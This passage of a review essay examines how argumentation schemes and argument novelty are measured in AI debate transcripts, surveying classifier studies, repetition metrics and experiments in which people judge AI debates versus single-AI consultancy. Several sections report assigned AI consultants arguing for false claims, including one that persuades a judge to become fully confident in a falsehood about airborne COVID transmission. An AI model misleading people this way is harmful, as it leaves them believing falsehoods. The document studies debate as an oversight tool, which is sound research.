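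Heinrich and colleagues got a similar result. On Kialo arguments, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.63 when it chose a scheme directly and 0.44 when it followed the key. BERT, a much smaller model that they trained on labelled examples, scored 0.72 and 0.68. The advantage of the key is that it shows where the errors arise. GPT-4o-mini often failed at the first question, whether the conclusion is about a course of action. It answered correctly for only three of ten arguments from consequences. A likely reason is that people who argue about the death penalty often describe its effects and leave the reader to conclude that the state should abolish it. (With ten test arguments per scheme, one argument moves a scheme's accuracy by ten points, so the smaller differences mean little.)

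Models also confuse schemes that overlap. In the Kialo tests they most often mislabelled arguments from cause to effect, usually as arguments from consequences or from example. Arguments from expert opinion were the next most often mislabelled. For example, "Masks reduce Covid transmission according to WHO" appeals to expert opinion but also gives a good consequence of wearing masks. The label determines whether the judge should ask about the WHO's evidence or the downsides of masks.

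The language models in these studies all date from 2024 or earlier. Current models are far stronger and would probably score higher, but errors in the expert labels limit the score they can reach. If two experts agree on 75% of arguments, and their mistakes are independent and rarely coincide, each is right about 87% of the time, so even a perfect classifier would match one expert's labels on only about 87% of the arguments. If the experts agree on half the arguments, the limit is about 71%.

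### Textbook arguments and real ones

The perfect score in the table was for arguments that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote to fit Walton's templates. These arguments include every premise explicitly and often nearly name their scheme. In one, the premises are that Nora Volkow is an expert in neuroscience and drug abuse research and that she asserts that legal cannabis can harm public health, and the conclusion is that legalising it is inadvisable. A model could recognise this as an argument from expert opinion with little understanding of it, because the first premise contains the word "expert".

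Real speakers state their premises less explicitly. In the template for argument from waste, stopping now would waste all of someone's previous efforts, this would be bad, and so they ought to continue. In the *Question Time* version, the speaker argues that there is still work to do because "we need to make sure that we embed the successes that we have had". The speaker never mentions waste, so the listener has to infer from "embed" that the successes could be lost, and from "successes" that losing them would be bad.

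Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues tested how much the missing parts matter by training one model (RoBERTa, a relative of BERT) on complete textbook arguments and another on the same arguments with some of the premises or the conclusion removed. On *Question Time*, the first scored 0.32 at recognising families of schemes and the second scored 0.50, so incomplete arguments were evidently better preparation for real ones. The second model still needed further training on real dialogue to reach the 0.62 in the table.

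The enthymemes from Kialo, by contrast, were only slightly harder than the other arguments. Most lacked only a conclusion, which a model could infer because the prompt included the question under debate. A missing premise is harder to recover, and spoken argument often depends on what someone said several minutes earlier. One argument in the Clinton–Trump corpus consists of remarks that the National Rifle Association protects the Second Amendment, that its members are very good people and that Trump is proud of its endorsement. Its official label is cause to effect, which few readers would guess from the words alone.

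Transcripts of AI debates probably fall between these extremes. Language models tend to write complete sentences and spell out their reasons, but a debater with a hundred words per turn has to leave things out, and a rebuttal relies on the speech it answers. The scores for generated arguments are therefore likely to be higher than an audit of such debates would achieve, and those for *Question Time* lower. Neither set of scores can be assumed to apply until experts have labelled a sample of the actual transcripts.

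### Recognising a scheme is not judging it

Correctly identifying an argument's scheme doesn't show whether the argument is good. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, argue that existing tests of fallacy detection hide this difference. They treat a fallacy as an argument that follows a scheme but fails one of its critical questions. For example, citing a talk-show host on the climate is a fallacious appeal to authority, but citing a climatologist isn't. The benchmarks contain almost no sound arguments that follow these schemes. Two annotators found only three among 183 supposedly non-fallacious items from four benchmarks. A model can therefore do well by flagging every appeal to an authority.

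To test separately whether a classifier can recognize a scheme and whether it can judge how well the scheme is used, Singh and colleagues had a language model write two sound arguments for each fallacy in their sample. One used the same scheme as the fallacy and answered its critical question. The other was on the same topic but used a different scheme. A classifier they had trained on one of the benchmarks wrongly flagged 17% of that benchmark's own sound arguments, but 59% of the new ones that shared a fallacy's scheme. Three annotators checked 72 of these same-scheme arguments and confirmed that 67 were sound, so faulty test items explain little of the gap. When the new argument used a different scheme, the classifier gave it the label for that scheme 86% of the time and the label of the original fallacy 0.4% of the time. The classifier had learned to tell schemes apart but not to tell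 sound uses of a scheme from fallacious ones.

Newer language models not trained on the benchmark behaved the same way, but to a lesser degree. Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.6-27B gave arguments of the second type the label for their actual scheme about 70% to 87% of the time. Sonnet 5 flagged 38% of the sound arguments that shared a fallacy's scheme, compared with 24% of the benchmark's ordinary sound arguments. But when Singh and colleagues asked only whether an argument was fallacious, without asking for the type, all three models flagged the arguments that shared a fallacy's scheme less often than the ordinary ones. The claim that detectors react only to the scheme is therefore well supported for the trained classifier but less so for language models, whose errors depend heavily on what they are asked.

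This is fairly good news for counting schemes, because recent models can recognise eight common patterns in clear prose without special training. The test was easy, though, since the arguments were written to specification and a second model had removed those that didn't switch scheme as instructed. Scheme counts also don't measure the quality of an argument. Even an accurate classifier will report a new scheme when a debater turns from statistics to an unqualified "expert".

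### A labelling agent in a debate system

*R-Debater* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses scheme labels in a system that writes debate speeches. The system draws on a library of 1,000 past debates, mostly long speeches from Chinese tournaments. Its Scheme Annotation Agent prompts a language model with the definitions of seven schemes, including argument from example, expert opinion and analogy. The model lists every scheme it finds in a speech and gives a short reason for each, citing the text. For example, a passage about a company that improved after it listened to its employees is labelled as both causal argument and argument from example.

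Li and colleagues validated the agent's labels against expert annotations. The agent reached a kappa of about 0.72 and a precision of 0.82, meaning the experts had also found roughly four in five of the schemes it reported. These figures are good, and the material resembles an AI debate more closely than a television panel does. But the agent was still wrong in 13% of its yes-or-no decisions. With seven decisions per speech, it adds or misses nearly one scheme per speech on average.

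The agent also labels whole speeches of more than a thousand Chinese characters. Its labels can therefore show that a speech contains an argument from analogy, but not how many it contains or whether the analogy is the same as in the previous speech. To find out, a researcher would first have to divide each speech into separate arguments, which would introduce further errors.

### How wrong labels distort an audit

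When a debater makes ten arguments, all from expert opinion, a classifier with 70% accuracy will mislabel three of them on average. If those three get three different labels, the debater appears to have used four schemes.

This is close to the typical result. Suppose the list has seven schemes and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other six, so that each has a 5% chance of appearing on a given argument. The expected number of different labels after ten arguments is then

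$$1 + 6\left(1 - 0.95^{10}\right) \approx 3.4.$$

Suppose that a classifier labels each argument correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others, and that its errors are spread evenly over the other schemes on its list. If a debate contains ten arguments, all from expert opinion, a classifier with 24 schemes would report 3.8 different schemes on average. It would correctly report a single scheme only 3% of the time ($0.7^{10}$). The number of wrongly reported schemes also grows with the length of the debate. After thirty arguments from expert opinion, a classifier with seven schemes would report 5.7 on average, and new schemes would seem to keep appearing in later turns.

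Errors can also hide real variety. If another debater's ten arguments cover all seven schemes, three of them twice and four once, the same classifier will report about 6.1 schemes, because it will sometimes miss a scheme that appears only once. The measured difference between the two debaters is then 2.7 schemes, when the true difference is six. A study that compared debate with consultancy on this measure could easily miss a large difference.

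Some classifier errors distort the results more than others. If the classifier always labels expert opinion as argument from consequences, the first debater will seem to use two schemes instead of four. A verbatim repetition usually causes no problem, because it gets the same label as the original, right or wrong. Paraphrases are riskier, because a change of wording can change the label. If a debater restates one argument ten times in different words, the classifier may assign the restatements to different schemes, and the audit would then miss the repetition it should catch.

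If a debater used only one scheme in a debate, labeling errors would still produce five or more different labels about 15% of the time and six or more about 2% of the time, under the same assumptions (ten arguments, seven schemes, evenly spread errors). Six different labels are therefore fairly good evidence that the debater used more than one scheme, but four are no evidence of this.

Across many debates, a researcher can correct the totals with a confusion matrix. Experts label a sample of arguments, and the researcher records how often the classifier gives each label to arguments of each true scheme. If $M_{ij}$ is the probability that an argument of scheme $i$ gets label $j$, and $t_i$ is the true number of arguments of scheme $i$, then the expected number with label $j$ is

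$$o_j = \sum_i M_{ij}\, t_i.$$

The researcher knows the observed numbers $o_j$ and the matrix, and solves for the true numbers. For example, a set of 100 arguments might contain only arguments from expert opinion and arguments from consequences. The classifier recognises 80% of the arguments from expert opinion, and mislabels 10% of the arguments from consequences as expert opinion. If it reports 24 arguments from expert opinion, then $0.8t + 0.1(100 - t) = 24$, so the true number $t$ is about 20. If it reports 10, the estimate is zero, and all ten are probably mistakes.

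The correction applies to totals, so the researcher still won't know which of the 24 labels are wrong. It also needs good estimates of the error rates. If a classifier gets eight out of ten test arguments right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 45% to 97%. A matrix for seven schemes has 42 error rates to estimate, and one for 24 schemes has 552, more than the number of arguments in QT-Schemes. Merging schemes into families makes the matrix manageable and the labels more accurate, but debaters use up the shorter list sooner.

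The sample must also come from the same kind of text. A matrix from textbook arguments would show almost no errors, so it would correct very little. Within a debate, later turns may be harder to label than opening statements because they depend on what came before. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% as the debate goes on, false new schemes will accumulate in the rebuttals, where a researcher would most like to find real ones. A single matrix for the whole debate would not show this difference, so the experts need to label enough early and late arguments to estimate the errors separately.

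## What debate transcripts show about new and repeated arguments

Several researchers have measured how much language models repeat themselves and one another when they argue. They compared claims, wording or final answers, not argumentation schemes. Most studied multi-agent debate or essays, and none had a person judge a debate. Their results are therefore direct evidence about new wording and claims, but only indirect evidence about what a human judge would learn.

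### Measuring how often debaters return to a claim

Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, had four models debate 71 motions from the World Universities Debating Championship. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 took the speaking roles, two for the motion and two against. Each debate had eight turns: two openings, two rebuttals, two turns of cross-examination and two closing statements. Closing statements were four sentences long and all other turns were five. Every speaker saw the whole debate so far. Lai ran each motion in the six official languages of the United Nations, with the same models in the same roles, for a total of 426 debates.

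Another model, Llama-4-Scout, then split each turn into one to four argument units. For each unit it recorded the claim, the reasoning behind it, any evidence or example, and a type. It found 13,118 units, nearly four per turn. The types, such as "causal", "moral" and "economic", are Lai's own rather than from a published taxonomy, so they can't substitute for argumentation schemes.

Lai's main measure, prior-argument similarity, uses only the claims. An embedding model turns each claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, scaled to length 1. Let $z(a_{t,i})$ be the list for unit $i$ of turn $t$. Multiplying two such lists term by term and adding up the products gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical lists. Each unit is scored against its closest match from any earlier turn, by either side, and the score of a turn is the average over its $n_t$ units:

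$$r(a_{t,i}) = \max_{t'<t,\; j}\; z(a_{t,i})\cdot z(a_{t',j}), \qquad R_t = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t} r(a_{t,i}).$$

In an English debate about art, GPT-5.5 claimed in turn 4 that the quality of art can be "assessed objectively", and DeepSeek claimed in turn 6 that it can be "evaluated objectively". The pair scored 0.997, and the later claim adds at most new wording.

The average similarity for English debates was 0.66. This is hard to interpret by itself, because claims about the same motion will be fairly similar even when they make different points. Similarity also tends to rise during a debate even if debaters don't repeat themselves more, because later claims are compared with more earlier units. A claim in turn 2 is compared with about four and a claim in turn 8 with about 27, and the highest of 27 scores is usually higher than the highest of four. Lai found that similarity rose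 from turn to turn, but this could happen even if debaters kept making new claims at a steady rate. Closing statements also repeat earlier points by convention.

The measure is based only on the claim, so a debater who supports an old claim with a new study gets the same score as one who just restates it. This probably matters little for Lai's debates, because the models had no documents to quote and Lai told them not to fabricate statistics, which left them few ways to bring in new evidence. It would matter a great deal in a debate with information asymmetry, where a debater may defend the same claim with a different quotation each time.

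### What people count as repetition

To check the measure, annotators read 200 pairs, each an English or Chinese claim and its closest earlier claim. They labelled the later claim as new, topically related, a partial repetition or extension, or a substantive repetition. The annotators agreed well with one another, with a weighted kappa of 0.86, which counts larger disagreements more heavily. But their labels correlated only weakly with the similarity scores. Spearman's rho, which is 1 when two measures rank all the pairs in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated, was 0.195.

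Two pairs of arguments from Chinese debates illustrate the problem. In one, a speaker claimed that subscriptions weaken consumers' property rights, and a later speaker on the same side claimed that subscriptions replace ownership with permanent rental. Both annotators called this a substantive repetition, and the pair scored 0.778. The other pair scored almost the same, 0.759, but the later speaker turned a point about specialised funds and the risk to their investors against the side that had made it. A good rebuttal often resembles the argument it answers because it has to mention that argument.

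Lai also tried using a language model to judge each pair. Its rankings came closer to the annotators', with a rho of 0.553, but it called 167 of the 200 claims new, while the annotators' final version called none of them new. Researchers who automate this step can evidently find very different amounts of novelty in the same transcript.

The human labels are more informative than the scores. Weighted to represent all the English debates, they imply that 21% of claims after the opening turn substantively repeated an earlier claim. About 35% partly repeated or extended an earlier claim, and the remaining 44% were related to one only by topic. Because the sample is small, each figure could be off by eight or nine percentage points. The middle group is also ambiguous, because "the policy will cost jobs, especially in small towns" both repeats an earlier claim about jobs and adds something to it.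 Still, models that debated a motion for eight turns seem to have kept making claims that people did not regard as repetition.

Even the most similar pairs were mostly not restatements. Lai took 200 pairs from the top tenth of similarity scores and had DeepSeek-Chat label what the later claim was doing. It labelled 28.5% as redundant restatement, 35.0% as rebuttal or response, and 36.5% as refinement or extension. (Lai checked only 20 of these labels by hand, so the exact shares are uncertain.)

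This mixture affects Lai's main finding, that Chinese debates are more repetitive than English ones. Chinese was the only language to score higher than English with all three embedding models Lai tried, by about 0.05 each time, and the difference appeared for all four debaters. The top tenth included 13.7% of Chinese claims and 6.3% of English claims. But DeepSeek-Chat labelled only 17% of the Chinese pairs there as restatements, compared with 40% of the English ones. Multiplying these rates suggests that restatements in the top tenth make up about 2.3% of all Chinese claims and 2.5% of all English claims, a negligible difference. When Lai machine-translated 30 of the Chinese debates into English and scored them again, most of the gap disappeared. Much of it therefore seems to come from how embedding models represent Chinese, and the measure could similarly mislead a researcher comparing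 two debate formats.

### Asking debaters for something new

Lai reran all the debates with an added instruction that each speaker introduce at least one new argument, example, causal mechanism, effect on some group, or tradeoff, and extend any earlier point it mentioned. Similarity fell slightly in every language, from 0.66 to 0.64 in English.

The fall looks small partly because the instruction asked for only one new item per turn. If only one of the four units in each turn changed, that unit's similarity would have fallen by about 0.09. A stricter instruction told the models to silently review the whole debate, list every argument made so far and restate none of them. In a smaller test on ten motions, it lowered English similarity by 0.03. Either the models could not comply fully, or the measure can't detect when they do, because a new argument about the same motion will still share much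 of its vocabulary with the old ones.

Gemini-3.5-Flash scored the English and Chinese debates from 1 to 10 without knowing which ones had the extra instruction. For each 0.01 rise in similarity, scores were 0.16 points lower for how well the argument developed and 0.10 points lower for the quality of the final arguments. This analysis included debates with and without the instruction, so part of the link may come from the instruction affecting both similarity and scores. Among English debates without the instruction, the rank correlation between similarity and development was a modest −0.29.

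The extra instruction raised the development score by about 0.9 points in both languages. It raised the score for engaging with the other side by 0.7 points in English but only 0.1 in Chinese. Similarity fell by nearly the same amount in both languages, so a lower similarity score doesn't guarantee a more useful debate.

For 20 of the motions, Lai also had Gemini score the debates as they stood after four, six and eight turns. Gemini rated the quality of the available arguments at about 8.2 out of 10 after four turns, and the next four turns didn't measurably raise the score. The later claims may have been less important than the early ones, but a score that high after four turns also left little room for an increase.

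### A second round with the same evidence

A panel checking facts has less room to come up with new arguments than speakers debating a motion. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) gave three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat a claim and a set of evidence, and asked whether the evidence supported the claim. Ji told one copy to be sceptical, another to defend the claim, and the third to check it as an expert in the field. Each gave a verdict, read the others' arguments and answered again. The panel's final verdict was then set by a fixed rule, mainly a majority vote. Ji used 1,950 examples from six public test sets and ran each in six speaking orders.

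To measure novelty, Ji compared the embedding of each second-round argument with those of everything the panel had written in the first round. A distance of 0 means the argument added nothing measurable by this method. The median over about 61,000 arguments was 0.068, and only one in twenty exceeded 0.35. Second-round arguments were closer to what the other two agents had written (a median distance of 0.088) than to the same agent's own first argument (0.145). The agents may have been adopting their peers' points, but the distance could also be smaller because each agent had two peer arguments to match and only one of its own.

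A low figure was likely because all three agents were the same model with the same evidence, so none could produce a source that the others lacked. Embedding distance can also miss the most useful kind of addition. If an agent repeats its whole argument but corrects one date, the text barely changes, but the correction may determine whether the evidence supports the claim.

Ji concludes that discussion mostly changed the panel's threshold for accepting a claim and seldom added evidence. Ji bases this partly on a comparison between the panel and a single model, shown here in percentage points. Recall is the share of supported or unsupported claims that the system classified correctly.

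| Test set | Change in accuracy | Change in recall, supported claims | Change in recall, unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC (Wikipedia, subtle edits) | +8.5 | +18.0 | −1.1 |
| Four WiCE claims joined together | +2.0 | +3.6 | +0.3 |
| RAGTruth (text generated from retrieved sources) | +2.0 | −6.7 | +10.7 |
| HaluEval (answers to questions) | +0.5 | +2.4 | −1.3 |
| WiCE (Wikipedia claims) | −2.0 | −8.0 | +4.1 |
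| SciFact (scientific claims) | −4.4 | −7.1 | −1.7 |

The changes in accuracy are statistically reliable only for VitaminC, the joined claims and SciFact. On four of the six sets, one kind of recall rose while the other fell, as we would expect if a judge became more lenient or more strict without getting better at telling good claims from bad ones. VitaminC fits this pattern less well, because the panel recognised many more supported claims with very little loss in the other kind of recall.

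The comparison has a serious confound, which Ji acknowledges. The single model was GPT-5 mini, while the panel consisted of GPT-5.5 Chat. The two models may differ in strictness even without discussion, so the table can't isolate the discussion's effect. When Ji replaced GPT-5 mini with a reasoning model on three of the test sets, the panel went from leading by 8.5 points on VitaminC to trailing by 1.3.

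Comparisons within the panel avoid this problem. Ji used an automatic search to rewrite the agents' instructions, and the best version corrected seven of 120 verdicts without making any correct ones wrong. The panel had previously abstained in all seven cases, so the new instructions had made it more likely to commit to an answer. Another 49 verdicts were wrong under every set of instructions. The agents also tended to err on the same cases. The correlation between the advocate's errors and the domain expert's ranged from 0.67 to 0.93 across the test sets, so a second vote from the same model often added little. These results support the threshold reading, although they concern instructions and voting more than the second round itself.

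In another test, however, discussion improved the verdicts even though a typical second-round argument contained little that was new. On WiCE, the panel was right 83.6% of the time when the agents could read the earlier arguments and 78.8% when Ji hid them. An agent may have noticed a sentence in the evidence only after reading a peer's argument about it.

### Disagreement without a change of mind

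A model that meets a good argument it had not considered might be expected to change its answer. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, examined how often this happens, using 50 survey questions on political and social issues that have no correct answer. Committees of two or three models answered independently and then replied to one another. Some committees consisted of copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some of different GPT-5.6 models, and some of models from three developers (GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling). At each turn Qian instructed the speaker to seek common ground, instructed it to be hostile, or left the tone open. The analysis has five layers:

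- Layer A is the agreement that a model reported with the message it was answering. Under friendly instructions, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement, depending on the committee. Under hostile instructions, only 10% to 19% did.
- Layer B is the agreement in the text of the reply, as rated by a model from another developer that could not see the reported label. The two matched in 82% to 92% of cases, so the hostile replies really did contain more disagreement.
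- Layer C is whether the model changed its answer after a turn in a two-member debate. It did so in only 4% to 5% of cases. Most changes came when a model strongly agreed with a peer who had just disagreed with it.
- Layer D is how strongly a model held its position, measured by the probabilities that Qwen and Inkling gave to different responses. The probability of the answer a model already held stayed above 90% on average. Qwen's endorsement of its own earlier reasoning was weaker, however, after it read a peer's objection than after it read filler text of similar length. When both models continued to disagree, the rating was 5.8 instead of 6.7 on a seven-point scale. Inkling's hardly changed.
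- Layer E compares each model's initial answer with the one it gave at its last turn. They were the same in 92% to 97% of cases.

Qian also secretly instructed some models to oppose whatever their peer had said. The share of recipients that replied with qualified disagreement rose from 26% to 76%, but the share that changed their answer rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%.

Measuring a debate by how much the participants disagree will therefore overestimate how much it changes their answers. Whether the arguments failed because they were old is less clear. Qian suggests that models with the same prompt and similar knowledge rarely have anything to tell one another, and that debaters should receive different information or tools. The one change of answer that Qian describes in detail fits this, because the model changed its answer when its peer pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question,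 which it had not considered. But Qian didn't measure whether the arguments were new, and a simpler explanation is that a model becomes committed to an answer once it has stated it. Qwen gave its chosen answer an average probability of 46% before it had stated any answer and 93% afterwards, and a model this committed may ignore a new argument as easily as an old one.

An objection can also lead a model to change its reasons but not its answer. In one debate, Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed from the start that university education matters more for boys than for girls. Terra still challenged two of Inkling's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling conceded both points and dropped its appeal to rights. A count of changed answers would miss this exchange, even though it showed readers that a reason was weak.

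A changed answer also doesn't show that a model encountered a good argument. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) studied multi-agent debate on questions that have correct answers, using three small models that are now old. The models changed their answers readily, but more often from right to wrong than the reverse. They were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it, which suggests that they were responding partly to how many agents gave each answer. Telling the models that only correct answers would earn a reward didn't reliably help.

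### How many arguments models draw on

How new the arguments in a debate are depends partly on how many arguments the debaters can make. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares essays by people and models on the same questions. The human essays came from 195 debates in the *New York Times* series Room for Debate, where invited writers contributed about 350 words each, and from 61 forums in the *Boston Review*, where replies were about three times as long. Five models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Minimax, wrote 23,381 essays on these questions.

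Gemini 3 Flash extracted each essay's main argument and the sub-arguments supporting it. It then compared arguments in pairs and labelled each pair equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. Kim and colleagues counted the first two labels as a match. On 100 pairs of main arguments, Gemini agreed with each of two human annotators 93% of the time on whether the arguments matched, which makes these labels much more trustworthy than Lai's similarity scores.

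A large group of essays is more likely than a small one to contain a match for any given argument. The unique rate corrects for this by asking what share of arguments would have no match in a random sample of $m$ arguments from a group of $N$:

$$U_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left.\binom{N-1-d_i}{m-1} \middle/ \binom{N-1}{m-1}\right.,$$

where $d_i$ is the number of other arguments in the group that match argument $i$. If nine people write about a question and one other person makes the same argument as you, then a sample of five that includes your argument will include four of the other eight. Your match is among them half the time, so the formula counts your argument as half unique ($35/70$).

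| Arguments compared | Unique, human writers | Unique, models |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Sub-arguments, *New York Times* | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Sub-arguments, *New York Times*, only equivalent ones count as matches | 94.9% | 60.6% |

One question was whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep up the hygiene that prevents disease but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made the same argument. Others wrote that standards of hygiene differ between cultures, that the obsession began in the 19th century and advertising has kept it going, or that religious purification is a search for the sacred.

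The contrast is real, but the 3.4% figure exaggerates it. Kim and colleagues used only the most typical main argument from each model's answers, which removes whatever variety the model showed across several attempts. Editors invited the human writers and presumably chose people who would say different things. Memory of the published debates probably doesn't explain the models' agreement. In the six most recent *Boston Review* forums, which some of the models could not have seen in training, 84.0% of human main arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models'.

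Sub-arguments matter more for AI debate, because a debater who must defend an assigned answer can vary only the support for it. Kim and colleagues compared sub-arguments in 16 *New York Times* debates where people and models had made the same main argument. The results depend heavily on the definition of a match, as the last row of the table shows. If only equivalent sub-arguments count, most of the models' sub-arguments were unique too, because the models made related points more often than identical ones. By this standard the models supplied many new claims, but a judge might well regard several of them as variations on a single reason.

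When Kim and colleagues told each model to write a set of essays that differed as widely as possible, the share of unique main arguments rose to between 45% for GPT-5.5 and 82% for Gemini. The human share was 62% here because this comparison included every writer, not just samples of up to five. But a typical model still found only about half of the distinct main arguments that the human writers had made. All five models together found 74%, including 98% of the arguments that several people had made but only 68% of those made by one person. Roughly half of the models' arguments matched none of the human ones. Some of these may have been good, since the average debate had only five or six human writers, who can't have covered everything worth saying.

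The supporting reasons were harder to vary. When the models were told to differ, 23% of their sub-arguments were unique. Kim and colleagues also gave the models a human writer's main argument, background and tone, and asked them to argue from that person's point of view. When one model did this for several writers, only 18% of its sub-arguments were unique, compared with 41% of the writers' own. A debater that plays different characters may therefore give the judge much the same reasons each time.

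An opponent with an assigned side brings different reasons. In 26 debates with clear sides, Kim and colleagues compared essays arguing strongly for the proposition with essays arguing strongly against it. On average, 12.7% of the sub-arguments in a pair of opposing model essays matched one in the other essay, compared with 6.5% for human essays. So even models that drew on a narrow range of arguments overlapped little when they argued opposite sides. This indirectly supports debate over consultancy, where the judge hears only one side, though the essays were written independently and did not respond to each other.

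Training could further reduce the variety of arguments. Six automatic evaluators, including reward models trained on human preferences, tended to prefer essays whose main argument also appeared in other essays over essays with a unique one. They did so in 59% to 75% of the debates, depending on the evaluator. Common arguments may often be common because they are good, but a debater trained to score well with such an evaluator could learn to use familiar arguments even when an unusual one was better.

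### Hints about kinds of reasoning

None of these measurements shows whether models use few schemes or many, but Kim and colleagues report differences in how people and models support their points. People more often cited a specific case, such as what Hurricane Sandy revealed about flood protection. Models more often wrote that "research indicates" something, without naming the research. In Walton's terms, the human argument is close to an argument from example, while the models' argument resembles an appeal to expert opinion that gives the judge no expert to question. Models also moved straight from a supporting paragraph to a proposal more often than people did in the *New York Times* essays (29% of the time against 12%), which may mean that they relied more on schemes for recommending action.

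*Decoding Human and AI Persuasion in National College Debate* (Wu, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) came closer to labelling argumentation schemes. Students in American policy debate prepare evidence cards, each a source text with the key points underlined, the passages to read aloud highlighted, and a short title stating the argument. Wu and colleagues gave the source texts from 30 college students' cards to a GPT-4 model, which produced its own underlining, highlights and titles. They then recorded which kinds of persuasion each card contained.

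The students used cause-and-effect reasoning in 29 cards and the model in 11. The model relied on widely accepted facts in 14 cards and the students in six. They cited experts about equally often, in 21 and 20 cards, which is unsurprising because they were working from the same sources. Each used statistics in five cards. The cause-and-effect and expert categories correspond roughly to Walton's schemes of argument from cause to effect and argument from expert opinion.

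The large difference in causal reasoning may arise because the model highlighted an average of only 24 words to read aloud, compared with the students' 67, which left it little room to explain how one thing leads to another. Wu and colleagues report no kappa for these labels, all 30 cards concern a single resolution, and the model is several generations old. The cards were also prepared before any opponent had answered them, so they can't show whether the students or the model would have switched to another kind of reasoning in reply to an objection.

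## Experiments in which people judge AI debates

People who read an AI debate have usually judged more accurately than people who consulted a single AI. But a debate differs from a consultation in several ways. The judge reads a case for the other answer, sees each side attack the other's case, and often reads twice as much text. In the most detailed results, debate helped by making judges who were already right less likely to abandon their answer, but it didn't correct more mistakes than a single AI did.

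### Debates about a hidden text

The first experiments used hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues tried one-turn and then two-turn debates, but neither helped people answer, as Carro and colleagues recount. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that judges did better with debate than with consultancy in their experiment with hidden short stories. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models also helped in this setting, and that optimising the debaters for persuasiveness helped further. Their human judges were right up to 88% of the time, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025).

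Each fresh quotation in such a debate is new evidence in the strict sense, because the judge has no other access to the story. This explains how a judge can do better than guessing, but not why debate beat consultancy, since the consultants could quote just as much. The opponent must have made the difference, perhaps by quoting a passage that a dishonest consultant would have left out.

### COVID-19 claims and judges with opposed beliefs

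Rahman and colleagues replaced the stories with 121 true and false claims about COVID-19. One was that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

A judge first rated a claim as true or false and gave a confidence level. GPT-4o then took part in three rounds, either as two debaters or as one consultant, and the judge could ask questions in each round. The AI systems could cite a collection of web pages that included misinformation supporting the false side. The judges couldn't read these pages, so they had to decide from what the AI systems told them. Rahman and colleagues analysed 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

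| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by seven points in both groups. Mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, while sceptics were only five points more accurate, which could be due to chance. Debate's advantage differed between the groups only because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. That difference may also be due to chance, since a statistical test of whether debate's advantage depended on prior belief was inconclusive.

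The way Rahman and colleagues chose the judges weakens the comparison. All 68 judged consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful on average, and they had already seen GPT-4o argue for falsehoods. Accuracy before the exchange was nearly the same in both conditions, so the debate judges knew little more about the claims, but their experience and care could have helped them resist a bad argument.

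Judges in consultancy mostly followed the consultant. By Rahman and colleagues' figures, judges were right in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth and in 37% when it argued for the falsehood. Even without an opponent, the consultant was somewhat more persuasive when it argued for the truth. Judges who started out wrong switched 75% of the time when it argued for the right answer, while those who started out right switched 51% of the time when it argued for the wrong one.

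A consultant may need very little material to mislead someone. One sceptical judge started out 75% confident in the true claim that air conditioning had been shown to carry droplets containing the coronavirus. The consultant, who had to argue that the claim was false, first cited a study of a Guangzhou restaurant where air conditioning may have helped to spread droplets, but blamed the direction of the airflow and said the real danger was poor ventilation. The judge asked how long the virus survives in the air, and then whether air conditioners recirculate air that contains it. The consultant made its point about ventilation in all three rounds. In the second, it added that researchers had found viral RNA in ventilation systems but had not linked it to any infection. In the third, it repeated this nearly word for word and cited one more news article. The judge ended 100% confident that the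 claim was false.

An opponent could have replied well without new evidence by pointing out that the Guangzhou study, which the consultant had cited, was a case of air conditioning carrying droplets. The judge needed this new claim about old evidence, but nobody in the exchange had a reason to make it.

### Ten technical topics

Carro and colleagues did not hide any text, and they chose topics on which most people have only weak opinions. The ten topics included supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion, quantum computers, images of black holes and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each topic they wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement. Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, played both debaters and the consultant. The researchers analysed 507 human judgments across five experiments. Each participant read only one debate or took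 part in one consultancy, so practice could not affect the results as it may have for Rahman and colleagues.

Participants first said which of two general views of the topic they believed, such as whether or not engineers have built working supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept the numbers of people with the right and wrong views roughly equal. Participants then chose between two specific statements, read the debate, and chose again. In the supersonic example, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market. The false statement was that the United States funded exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable.

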